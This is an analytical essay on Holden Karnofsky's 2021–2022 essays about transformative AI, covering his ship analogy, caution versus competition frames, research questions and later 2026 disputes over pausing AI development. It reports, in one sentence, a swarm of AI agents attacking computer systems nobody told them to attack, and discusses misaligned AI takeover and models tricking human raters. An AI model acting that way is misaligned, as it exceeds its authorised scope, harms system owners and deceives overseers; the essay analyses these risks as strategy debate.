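# Holden Karnofsky's essays on how to act in the "most important century", 2021–2022

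## The "most important century" argument and five ways to improve the world

Holden Karnofsky is an American grantmaker and blogger. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for global health and development charities with good evidence behind them, and by 2021 was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation. Both organisations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. In July 2021 he started a blog, Cold Takes, and spent much of that summer on a series of posts arguing that advanced AI could make the 21st century the most important one humanity ever has.

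In four essays, Karnofsky considered what anyone should do about that thesis. "How to make the best of the most important century?" appeared on September 14, 2021 and compares the fear of developing AI recklessly with the fear of the wrong people leading. "Call to Vigilance" closed the series a day later. "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny" followed on November 9, as an aside in a different series about whether life has been getting better. The fourth essay, from February 2022, lists research questions.

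### What the series argues

Karnofsky makes two central claims in his introduction to *The Most Important Century*. The first is that people will probably develop technologies this century that end the period in which "humans as we know them" are the main force in world events. The second is that whatever takes over, which he suggests could be digital people, misaligned AI or something else, will then build very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He thought it unclear whether this would be good or bad, but considered it important that it could go many ways and that people alive now have a chance to affect the outcome.

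The first claim relies on an old idea from the economics of growth: more resources feed more people, who have more ideas, which produce more resources. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary of the whole, Karnofsky illustrates this loop with eight people who have eight units of food and one idea each. Each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5, so together the eight ideas multiply it by about 25.6. That gives 205 units, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. He thinks the economy worked this way for most of history. Then, a couple of hundred years ago, population growth levelled off, and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous.

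The right kind of AI could restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas, because extra resources would buy more AIs, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do research itself. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity within the century. Physical limits would stop this growth at some point, but a great deal of technology could arrive before then.

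One such technology is digital people, hypothetical computer-run minds like human ones. Their operators could copy them, run them at different speeds or reset them. Karnofsky imagines a world without disease or material poverty, and also one in which a few rulers use virtual environments to make their power over everyone else permanent. He also discusses at length the possibility that PASTA systems end up with objectives of their own. The alignment problem is the technical problem of building powerful AI that does not pursue aims in conflict with human ones. That autumn, Karnofsky himself named two weak points in the argument. It depends on AI fully automating research, and on the resulting civilization becoming locked in and remaining stable.

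### The forecasts

Even if all this is true, it could still be centuries away, which is why much of the series is about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky uses a looser phrase, AI that brings "a new, qualitatively different future", which at least one reader complained was too vague to forecast. He still gives numbers, alongside several other estimates.

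| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own judgement | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey asked about "human-level machine intelligence", and slightly different wording produced much later dates. The biological anchors method estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could afford it. The estimate in the last row uses almost no information about AI except how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have spent, and that they had not yet succeeded.

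Open Philanthropy produced many of the underlying reports. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of what his research team there was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Open Philanthropy also paid for outside reviews, including some by machine learning researchers and economists, and Karnofsky reports that the reviewers found no conflict with any clear expert consensus. But he admits that there was no consensus in favour of the argument, unlike on climate change, and that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He answered that the field could take decades to mature, which was too long to wait, and that publicising the argument was the most likely way to attract someone who could show him any flaw in it.

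As of December 2026, the forecasts look too slow. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes AI beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. That is much of what Karnofsky meant by PASTA, and it comes ten years before the first date in the table. But whether AI is transformative depends on its effects as well as its abilities, and the effects may lag. *My AI Opinions* estimates a 50% chance that general AI will take less than ten years to spread through society.

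### Most important by what measure?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Karnofsky never says what would make one century more important than another. The series gives no measure of importance and no test for whether a century qualifies. His fullest definition begins "due to the transition", which mixes the reason for the claim into its meaning. The word "could" is also vague, although elsewhere he puts the chance that the claim is true "in one sense or another" at 15–30%.

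The vagueness matters because the prior probability is so low. Karnofsky notes that if civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior probability that this century is the most important one is below one in ten million. He replies that this century is unusual in many ways even without considering AI. For instance, growth is far faster than in most of history and cannot continue at this rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms. The critic answers that Karnofsky needs to connect "unusual" to "likely to produce transformative AI", and that he mostly leaves the connection to the reader's sense that these are wild times. Elsewhere he treats a galactic expansion 100,000 years from now as much the same as an earlier one "in the scheme of things", which is odd in an argument about one particular century.

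The objection seems right about the slogan, but it weakens the four essays less. What people should do depends on whether transformative AI is coming fairly soon and whether they can change how it goes, and neither question requires ranking centuries. Another forum reader suggested that earlier periods, such as the Cold War, may have offered better chances to influence AI, but conceded that this would not guide anyone's actions now. Karnofsky falls back on a similar point when he writes that the general idea would survive even if the literal claim were wrong. That position is fair, but it implies that he should not have used the literal claim as the title.

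### The world as a ship

The ship essay addresses a wider question than the other three. Someone could accept every forecast above and still prefer to buy malaria nets, campaign against capitalism or start a company. Karnofsky thinks people who make these choices often consider each other foolish or dishonest because they disagree about where the world is heading by default. He asks the reader to imagine the world as a ship and lists five ways to help the people on board.

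- Rowing gets the ship to its current destination faster. In the world this means advancing science, technology and growth, and his examples include the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the World Bank.
- Steering means anticipating future states of the world and acting to reach better ones. Work against climate change is the most familiar case.
- Anchoring holds the ship in place, or tries to make the world more like it was a generation or two ago. He associates it with social conservatives, though not only with them.
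- Equity is work for fairer relations among the passengers, such as redistribution, advocacy for marginalised groups or the Gates Foundation's research on global health.
- Mutiny challenges who runs the ship and on what terms. He cites the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the philanthropist Peter Buffett, who has called for "a new operating system".

The analogy doesn't settle which of these is best, because that depends on where the ship is heading. If the destination is pleasant, rowing makes sense. If only the first-class passengers will be let off there, equity matters more, and if the captain is a pirate, mutiny starts to look sensible. The only evidence about where the world is heading is its history, which is why Karnofsky gives history so much weight. He asks whether increases in wealth and technology have been good for people, whether anyone planned the improvement, and whether there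 is some reason to expect the future to differ from the past. People who answer these questions differently will disagree about what to do even if they want the same things for everyone.

Karnofsky supports rowing, with reservations. He finds it suspicious that so many of its advocates have spent their lives getting rich and now believe that creating wealth is the best way to help. In the abstract, he can think of about as many harms from growth as benefits, and he would not have known in the year 0 which would be greater. He is persuaded by the fact that life has got better for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, though he is much less sure about the several hundred thousand years before that. He therefore expects rowing to keep helping for the next few decades, but says he would be cautious rather than excited about a dramatic acceleration.

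A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* pointed out that this record covers only humans, and that the trend is unclear or negative if farmed animals are included. Karnofsky answered that factory farming may follow the same path as air pollution, which got worse and then better as countries grew richer, because meat substitutes will improve. He may be right, but his case for rowing then loses some of its appeal, which was that it needed no theory ("We don't know why, but it seems to be going well"). It now depends on a prediction about meat, as he more or less admits.

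Karnofsky rates equity highest of the five. He calls its record very good, credits it with civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, and doubts that growth alone would have produced the progress of the last two centuries. He usually favours equity work, but mentions the objections that some of it defeats its own purpose (a higher minimum wage might put poor people out of work) or hinders growth.

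Karnofsky is mostly unenthusiastic about anchoring. He thinks the previous generation or two are a poor model if life has been improving, and that people tend to exaggerate how good the past was. He also thinks the world will keep changing very fast whatever anyone wants, so stability isn't possible. He has some sympathy for the demand that change be gradual, but thinks nearly all change in developed countries already is.

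Karnofsky feels he understands mutiny the least of the five categories. He finds that people use the language of systemic change for three things: revolutionary measures like abolishing private property, much more redistribution, and an angry tone with no particular policy. He is sceptical of the first and sympathetic to the other two. He argues that there are few specific proposals for revolution, that sudden change has usually gone worse than gradual change, and that poverty was normal long before capitalism.

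Readers offered as counterexamples the American Revolution, the Meiji Restoration that turned Japan into an industrial power, and the revolts that ended Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. Others answered that the Americans had kept most of their existing institutions, including the common law. On that account, the cases show that a mutiny can succeed when it leaves most institutions in place, which is still more than Karnofsky concedes in his essay. Readers also noticed that nearly all his mutineers are on the left. Donald Trump's presidency and Brexit drew on a similar conviction that the system had failed, and anarcho-capitalists want changes as radical as any Marxist's. If mutiny includes all of these, doubts about abolishing private property are not enough to reject it.

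The list also has no place for maintenance. People who keep power grids, courts and vaccination programmes working are not speeding the ship up or turning it, and they are not anchoring either, since Karnofsky defines anchoring as resisting change. Much of what he credits to rowing and equity would fail without their work.

### Does the case for steering hold?

Steering is where Karnofsky's sympathies lie, and also where he has the most explaining to do. He associates it with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to ask which technologies should come sooner and which later, where most people are simply for or against technology. His argument runs roughly like this:

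1. Steering has a poor record so far.
2. That is largely because the events that mattered were too hard to see in advance.
3. Some are now visible, above all climate change and advanced AI.
4. Today's steerers forecast more rigorously than earlier ones did, and few other people are trying.

So steering should go much better from here than its past suggests.

Karnofsky calls historical communism, which aimed explicitly at a long-run utopia, an embarrassment for steering. Longtermists have looked for cases in which someone foresaw a particular development more than 10 to 20 years away and successfully intervened, but he thinks they "haven't come up with much". A footnote lists early action on the ozone layer, nuclear nonproliferation and perhaps American policy in the Cold War as possible examples. Even if these count, they are of limited help as precedents for transformative AI, which did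 not exist in 2021, because nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals already existed when people acted against them.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which another forum reply disputes. The reply suggests that past steerers may have seen the obstacles well enough but failed to steer around them. It argues that Marx's fear that capitalism, left alone, would impoverish nearly everyone was not unreasonable, and that the labour movements socialism inspired may be part of why this did not happen. It attributes the disasters to the planned remedy and the planners' certainty. On this view, obstacles are easier to see than to steer around, so seeing them more clearly does little good without knowing which actions would avoid them. Karnofsky comes close to conceding this in *The "most important century" blog post series*, where he writes that "many things we can do might make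 things better or worse".

Karnofsky has been at least partly vindicated on the third step. His warning about AI was sound, even though the case for it in 2021 depended on a handful of reports, several of them from his own organisation, while climate change had a large scientific field behind it. His timing was less accurate. Much of steering depends on knowing when something will happen as well as whether it will, and anyone who planned around his median of 2060 would have expected decades to prepare, which now looks unlikely.

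The fourth step adds less than it seems to. Karnofsky's evidence that longtermists forecast better is his own impression of their discussions, given in a footnote, and long-range forecasts take decades to check. He also says that people avoid steering mostly for good reasons, because its track record is poor. Neglect makes steering more worthwhile only if steering works, so this step depends on step two.

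The same forum reply also suggests steering narrowly. Its author thinks that preparing for pandemics is less likely to backfire than persuading humanity to spend ages reflecting on its values, and that opposing research which makes viruses more dangerous is safer than pushing to slow AI progress. As historical support, the author argues that abolitionists and civil rights campaigners had concrete goals and did well, while communists and other grand planners started from theories and did terribly. The author grants that the examples may be picked to fit. They are also weaker evidence about steering because abolitionists were fighting an existing wrong, which counts as equity under Karnofsky's definitions. Still, the advice seems sound, and it is awkward for Karnofsky because guiding the whole world through the arrival of transformative AI is about as broad as steering can be.

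The danger ahead, which Karnofsky gives as a reason for steering, is also a reason for a kind of anchoring. A commenter observed that a driver who senses danger usually does well to brake, whatever the danger turns out to be. Similarly, it makes sense for a ship to slow down when there are more icebergs than usual, even if it was right to go at full speed on the open sea. Braking also requires less knowledge of where the icebergs are, although another reader asked what happens if a dragon is chasing the ship. Karnofsky allows for this in a parenthesis that exempts the "caution" frame, his name for the worry about developing AI too fast, from his general lack of interest in anchoring.

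### Turning the analogy on effective altruism

Karnofsky counted longtermists among the steerers. A member of the effective altruism movement soon asked whether they were steering their own movement. Here rowing means increasing the movement's power, through recruits, money and allies in government, and steering means improving its aims and checking that it really pursues them. Rowers worry that the movement will grow too slowly to matter, and they can see criticism as an obstacle to recruitment. Steerers worry that it will grow in the wrong direction, and they will tolerate some bad criticism to get good criticism.

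The author thought the movement needed more steering, and gave three reasons. Growth was going well and had plenty of people working on it. A movement's habits become harder to change as it gets bigger. Committed members had also already left because they disliked the direction and saw too little effort to correct it. The author proposed prizes for good-faith critiques, research into how longtermism might do harm, a paid "red team" of two to four people to find fault, and a yearly review of whether anyone had acted on the results. Monrad (2022), in *Four categories of effective altruism critiques*, sorts such criticism by whether it targets the movement's moral assumptions, empirical assumptions, institutions or social norms.

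The author also acknowledged that beliefs about AI could make rowing look urgent, since the movement needs influence quickly if catastrophe is close. This fits uncomfortably with the ship essay, because short timelines lead Karnofsky to favour steering the world but give his allies a reason to stop examining their own direction.

One commenter doubted that anyone could tell steering from the other categories in practice. A call to stop and reconsider longtermism might be steering or anchoring, and a call to hear more voices might be steering or equity. The commenter suspected that "steering" had come to sound flattering, partly because Karnofsky had used it for what effective altruists do. The author accepted much of this and admitted disagreeing with some of the movement's current direction, as well as wanting more attention to direction in general.

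## Caution, competition and the call to vigilance

Steering requires deciding which futures are better and which actions lead to them. Karnofsky had addressed both questions in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, two months before the ship essay. He was fairly confident about the first but admitted that he mostly could not answer the second.

### Four transitions, from worst to best

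Karnofsky ranks four ways that today's humans could stop being the main force in world events, starting with the worst.

1. Misaligned AI. AI systems end up with objectives of their own and spread through space pursuing them. They push humans aside, or wipe them out if humans get in the way.
2. Adversarial Technological Maturity, his name for a world where rival coalitions with very advanced technology race or fight for influence. Digital people and well-behaved AIs could copy themselves without limit, so the fastest and least careful party might soon outnumber everyone else. One person and their copies could end up ruling much of the galaxy for good, and others might start a war early to prevent that.
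3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and agree on limits. For example, each country or person might get to create a certain number of digital people, with legal rights, in a certain region of space.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out a fair compromise about what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the "Long Reflection".

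The order isn't absolute. Karnofsky notes that a struggle won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

The ranking already favours one side of the argument that follows, because it sorts futures by how well people coordinate and largely leaves out who is coordinating. Someone who cares most about who holds power might prefer outright victory by a decent government to a careful treaty among dictatorships, and the essay doesn't show that this person is wrong.

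### The two frames

Under what Karnofsky calls the caution frame, the main danger is developing transformative AI too fast or recklessly. The case for this view is strong if the two worst outcomes are likely. A misaligned system would be a disaster whoever built it, so there is nothing to gain by building one first. More time would allow more alignment research and more trust between rivals, but each developer that hurries makes it harder for the others to wait. Supporters of caution therefore want better relations between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the conferences that bring scientists together to reduce the risk of war. They also want governments and investors to stop funding AI research so heavily, and companies to think harder before they publish or scale up their work.

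Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped developing AI would be very unlikely to forget to start again.

People who hold the competition frame care most about which country, company or people lead on transformative AI. If one country gets there first, its government may decide how the world handles an explosion of new technology. An authoritarian government could use that position to make its rule permanent, while a better one might leave the future open for everybody. And if someone is going to build the technology anyway, standing aside leaves those decisions to others. People who think this way want to increase AI investment in less authoritarian countries and speed up companies whose leaders seem wise.

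Competition in this sense is a strategy for the years before advanced AI exists. It need not lead to Adversarial Technological Maturity, a situation that might come afterwards, because one country could win by such a margin that no struggle follows. Karnofsky also points out that someone who favors caution might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later.

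He feared that people would overrate competition, and gave several reasons:

- Beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an accident that hurts everyone.
- People are too sure who the good guys are.
- Speeding up a company or country can be lucrative and fun.
- Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, while falling behind a frightening rival does not.

These reasons to expect a bias don't show that the competition frame is mistaken. To argue that, Karnofsky relies on his ranking of outcomes and the real chance of the two worst. He says the caution frame has "an awful lot going for it", but that he puts serious weight on both frames and doesn't know which is more useful.

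### Should anyone speed up a careful company?

The caution and competition frames conflict most directly over whether to help a company that seems more careful than its rivals. Suppose a donor could raise its chance of being first from 20% to 30%, but the extra competition would leave everyone a year less to prepare. Suppose also that a future with misaligned AI scores 0, a good future led by the careful company scores 100, and one led by a rival scores 80. These scores and probabilities are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the difficulty of alignment.

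| How hard alignment is | Risk of misaligned AI without the donation | Risk with it | Expected score without | Expected score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 83 | 84 |
| Very hard for everyone | 50% | 60% | 42 | 34 |
| Hard, but much less so for a careful company | 10% careful, 40% rivals | 12% careful, 42% rivals | 56 | 59 |

When alignment is easy, the donor should help, because the better leader is worth more than the small added risk. When alignment is very hard for everyone, the donor should not help, because losing the year does far more harm than the better leader can offset. Karnofsky likewise observes that people who expect alignment to be very hard tend to favour caution, while those who expect it to be easy tend to favour competition.

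The last row complicates his view. If careful developers are much better at alignment, a hard alignment problem can be a reason to want them in the lead. The donation still helps in that case, but the benefit disappears if the lost year adds five percentage points of risk instead of two. The donor also has to pick the right company, because if it is no more careful than the others, the year is lost without any benefit.

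Similar reasoning appears in arguments about the AI company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as an attempt to lead the industry by example. He admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also "accelerates the field". CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but grants that it might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

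In 2021 nobody could say with authority which row of the table was right. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. It asked how much existential risk came from humanity doing too little technical safety research, and how much from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Answers ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with almost everything in between. In a more detailed private survey about doom before 2070, they ranged from under 1% to over 50%. Everyone asked in the informal survey had chosen to work on AI risk, so an average would be weak evidence of what informed people in general believe. The spread matters more, because two people at opposite ends of it could agree about everything else and still give the donor opposite advice.

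### How robust are the robustly helpful actions?

Karnofsky thought a few actions were clearly worth taking despite all this. A robustly helpful action is one that looks good under both frames, and he names four:

- technical research on the alignment problem
- research to gain strategic clarity, which means knowing enough about how AI will develop to tell which actions help and which harm
- making governments and societies "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers
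- spreading ideas and building communities of people who take the situation seriously, especially inside AI companies and governments

The usual objection is that some alignment research also speeds up AI. Karnofsky's first example of such research was training systems on human feedback so that their summaries fit what people want. OpenAI later used the same kind of training to make ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into the field. The method made models better behaved but also easier to sell, which is awkward for anyone in the caution frame. Other alignment work, such as figuring out how a model reasons, has less obvious commercial value, so the objection applies less to it.

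Recruitment has a similar problem, and some of the evidence comes from Karnofsky. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that people worried about safety had often been the first to notice what AI could do, and that some now work on making AI more capable because they are worried. He thinks progress would slow slightly if all of them left, and that others would soon have made the same discoveries. That would make the harm smaller, but he still concedes that building the community probably sped AI up.

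Spreading ideas about AI is riskier than Karnofsky allowed. He wanted more people to believe that AI could transform the world quickly, that alignment might be a serious problem, and that the goal should be a good outcome for everyone. But an official or investor could accept only the first belief, which on its own is a strong reason to race to develop AI.

Better government has fewer drawbacks, but it is slow and hard to bring about, which makes it a poor answer if transformative AI is close. Research for strategic clarity is the strongest item, though its results could still push people in either direction. The list seems good on balance, but "robustly" is too strong for at least half of it.

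Karnofsky wrote that even sending $1 trillion to the right place would not solve the problem, because too few people were paying attention and nobody knew what to buy.

### A call to vigilance

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky declined to make the usual call to action because he could not tell which of the obvious actions would help and which would do harm. He also worried that readers would rush to do something and then move on. He described his mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and compared humanity to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who do not know why it is going so fast or what comes next.

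Karnofsky asked readers to take any robustly good action open to them and otherwise to get into a better position to act later. That meant learning about AI, science, policy and national security, moving their careers in a relevant direction when they had the chance, and meeting people with the same interests. He thought the effective altruism community was the best place to meet them.

He also asked readers to fill in a form about their skills and interests. His job often required him to find a particular kind of person, either to work for an organisation he funded or to advise on some subject, and he expected to need this more often. In June 2024 he added a note pointing readers instead to a census by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of people interested in catastrophic risks from AI. He said it was more up to date and more likely to be used than his own form.

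This was reasonable advice for someone as uncertain as Karnofsky was. Its main weakness is that he never said what a vigilant person should watch for. Without some sign that the time to act has come, a reader could go on preparing indefinitely, or decide that the moment had already passed. By July 2025 Karnofsky thought the time had come. He told 80,000 Hours about 39 projects people could start, in areas such as detecting deception in AI models and stopping anyone from planting secret loyalties in them.

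### Karnofsky joins the race

By then Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. He had joined in January 2025 to advise it on the technology's risks. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founded it with her brother Dario and others, which gives Karnofsky a large financial stake in its success. According to the interview page, this would make it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked. He had also spent four years on OpenAI's board.

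Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by going fast whatever the others do. On that view, joining the race makes you part of the problem. Karnofsky thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, since some don't believe in the risks and others may not mind them. If Anthropic quit, he expects its rivals would be delighted and would pick up its investors and many of its staff. He compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers, where someone who fights back has not betrayed an agreement with them.

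His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a withdrawal then would have slowed progress more, though still only moderately, and that people would have done little with the extra time. That differs from his 2021 essay, which listed time for alignment research among the benefits of slowing down. The later view has some merit, since researchers can learn more from today's models than from the weak ones of 2019. But governments could also have used those earlier years to start building trust, which didn't require advanced models.

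Karnofsky still says that slower would be better, and that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development until developers could make a strong case for safety. So he shares the aims of the caution frame but works as people in the competition frame would recommend. His argument may well be right, but his 2021 warning that people would be drawn to competition because it is lucrative and exciting now applies to him.

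The same reasoning shaped Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that earlier versions required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic (2026) replaced this in February with version 3.0. Version 3.4, in effect since July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular reports on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem in which less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone.

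Karnofsky had pushed for the change for a year. He argued that the old policy set targets Anthropic could not meet without stopping for years, and gave it a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous. He also wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and that the leader of a race is often the most credible one to propose a draw. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists commitments Anthropic abandoned, including a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous, but notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

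If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down would solve it, but if some developers don't want to slow down on any terms, only governments can make them.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Karnofsky had told Wiblin he would be very surprised if people like Elon Musk secretly wished they could slow down. Events in 2026 partly contradicted that expectation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

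This is evidence against Karnofsky's description of the race, but it isn't conclusive. Agreeing in public is easy, and these companies are not the only ones in the race. Their leaders may also have changed their minds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says his concern grew after AI began to speed up its own development that summer, and after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn too little about alignment from the models of that time.

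Even companies that want to agree on a slowdown may not be able to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs say consumers are harmed when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate. They are suing over the coordinated kind of slowdown, which might work, but don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which Karnofsky considers unwise. Help from the federal government also looks doubtful, since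 President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an antitrust exemption.

Others want people to act without waiting for a deal. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that such an exodus would slow AI only slightly and make things worse overall, but he was mainly considering the loss of talent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works, and public attention could matter more than the lost staff. Karnofsky doubts this, partly because he has been open about his own fears and has seen little effect. His experience is weak evidence about resignations, since a warning from someone who stays in the job is easier to ignore.

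Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. This would address much of Karnofsky's worry about helping reckless rivals, because the company would lose only limited ground if he turned out to be right about them. It would also test his claim more directly than arguing about what other people privately want.

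Amodei still rejects a pause. In his November essay he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and asks for laws to control the pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Both combine caution with some competition, and they disagree most about how much time alignment needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require international coordination.

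## The eleven research questions of February 2022

In 2021 Karnofsky counted research for strategic clarity among his robustly helpful actions, but he didn't say what questions anyone should research. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022), published on February 24, lists eleven. He thought a lack of good research was holding back the cause he cared about most. He still thought it was worth building up money, political influence and contacts at AI companies, but he expected few good ways to use them until some hard questions had better answers.

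His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had already run into the same problem. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021), he reported that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, but they could not agree even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

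Karnofsky also wanted to correct three misconceptions that he thought were common among effective altruists:

- Plenty of people already think about abstract questions like these, so the real shortage is of money, power or connections. He estimated that all organisations combined employed fewer than 20 people who worked on them full time.
- Questions about alignment are only for people with a serious background in AI. He thought a talented generalist could catch up within a year.
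- The most creative people should look for problems that nobody has noticed yet. He thought his own questions were at least as interesting and probably more important.

A month earlier, Clarke (2022) had guessed in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. The two guesses are compatible, because Clarke also counted people who draft policies, lobby for them or recruit others.

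### The list

Four of the questions are about alignment, four about strategy and three about takeoff, the transition from limited to transformative AI. Karnofsky picked questions whose answers would change what people do.

| Topic | Question | What an answer would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How difficult should people expect alignment to be? | Whether to promote caution or help careful developers go faster |
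| Alignment | Which experimental results would show how difficult it is? | Which experiments to pay for, and which results to ask forecasters about |
| Alignment | Which well-defined research is likely to help with the hardest parts? | Where to direct grants, fellowships and new researchers |
| Alignment | Which result or product would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Whether to offer the prize, and for what |
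| Strategy | How good or bad are the possible long-run outcomes, relative to each other? | How much risk of misaligned AI to accept to keep AI out of the wrong hands |
| Strategy | How good or bad are medium-run outcomes, such as one country leading or AI arriving five years later? | Which country, company or pace of development to support |
| Strategy | What would a realistic best case look like? | What companies and governments should plan to do with aligned AI |
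| Strategy | What should a company or government do as it gets close to transformative AI? | What it should prepare now |
| Takeoff | What will the first hugely important uses of AI be? | Which industries to study or work in beforehand |
| Takeoff | Will takeoff be fast or slow? | Whether to concentrate on alignment and the leading developers or improve institutions generally |
| Takeoff | How should longtermist funders change their investments? | Where to put tens of billions of dollars |

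Karnofsky thought longtermist funders would gladly pay for the prize if someone designed it well, though he did not consider the $1 billion figure special. The hard part is knowing what to reward. In an appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, he warned that the prize would pull researchers away from their work, and that it would be a pity to launch one prize and then think of a better one.

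The prize depends on answers to the other alignment questions, because funders would first need to know which research both tackles the hardest parts of the problem and is clear enough for newcomers to join. Karnofsky thought almost no existing work did both, while some others thought a very large share did. He knew of fewer than ten people who spent even part of their time comparing research programmes.

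He also found it hard to describe even an imaginary experiment that would convince him an AI system was safe. He advised starting with a bad experiment, writing down what is wrong with it, and trying again. For example, researchers could train a language model to give answers that hurried human raters find helpful, honest and harmless, then see whether more careful raters agree. Agreement would be some evidence that the model had not simply learned to trick the first group. The obvious flaw is that a more capable model might trick both groups. When a reader asked what forecasters should try to predict, Karnofsky had no answer ready but suggested something like whether an AI system would steal at least $10 million.

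The takeoff question covers a wide range of speeds. At the fast extreme, an AI improves itself within weeks from "not very capable at all" to being able to take over the world, and a small organisation with a small head start could matter more than everyone else. In a middle case, the world takes five to ten years to go from normal growth to an economy that at least doubles every year. At the slow extreme, people get well over a decade of clear warning before any point of no return. Karnofsky doubted that someone could consistently expect both a very slow takeoff and transformative AI within a few decades.

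The investment question has the simplest case for mattering. Longtermist funders together held tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion, a low figure, would grow over ten years to about $16.3 billion at 5% a year and $17.9 billion at 6%, so one extra percentage point is worth about $1.6 billion. But higher returns usually mean more risk. How much risk a funder should take depends on how quickly each extra dollar becomes less useful, and nobody had worked that out.

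Karnofsky also suggested "mission hedging", which means choosing investments that pay off in the futures where money can do the most good. A funder who expects to be most useful if transformative AI comes soon might buy shares in companies that would profit from it. He doesn't discuss the resulting conflict of interest, in which people deciding whether AI should slow down would lose money if it did. He also noted that longtermist funders held a disproportionate amount of cryptocurrency and might need to balance it. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the largest longtermist donors, went bankrupt that November.

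### How hard is alignment?

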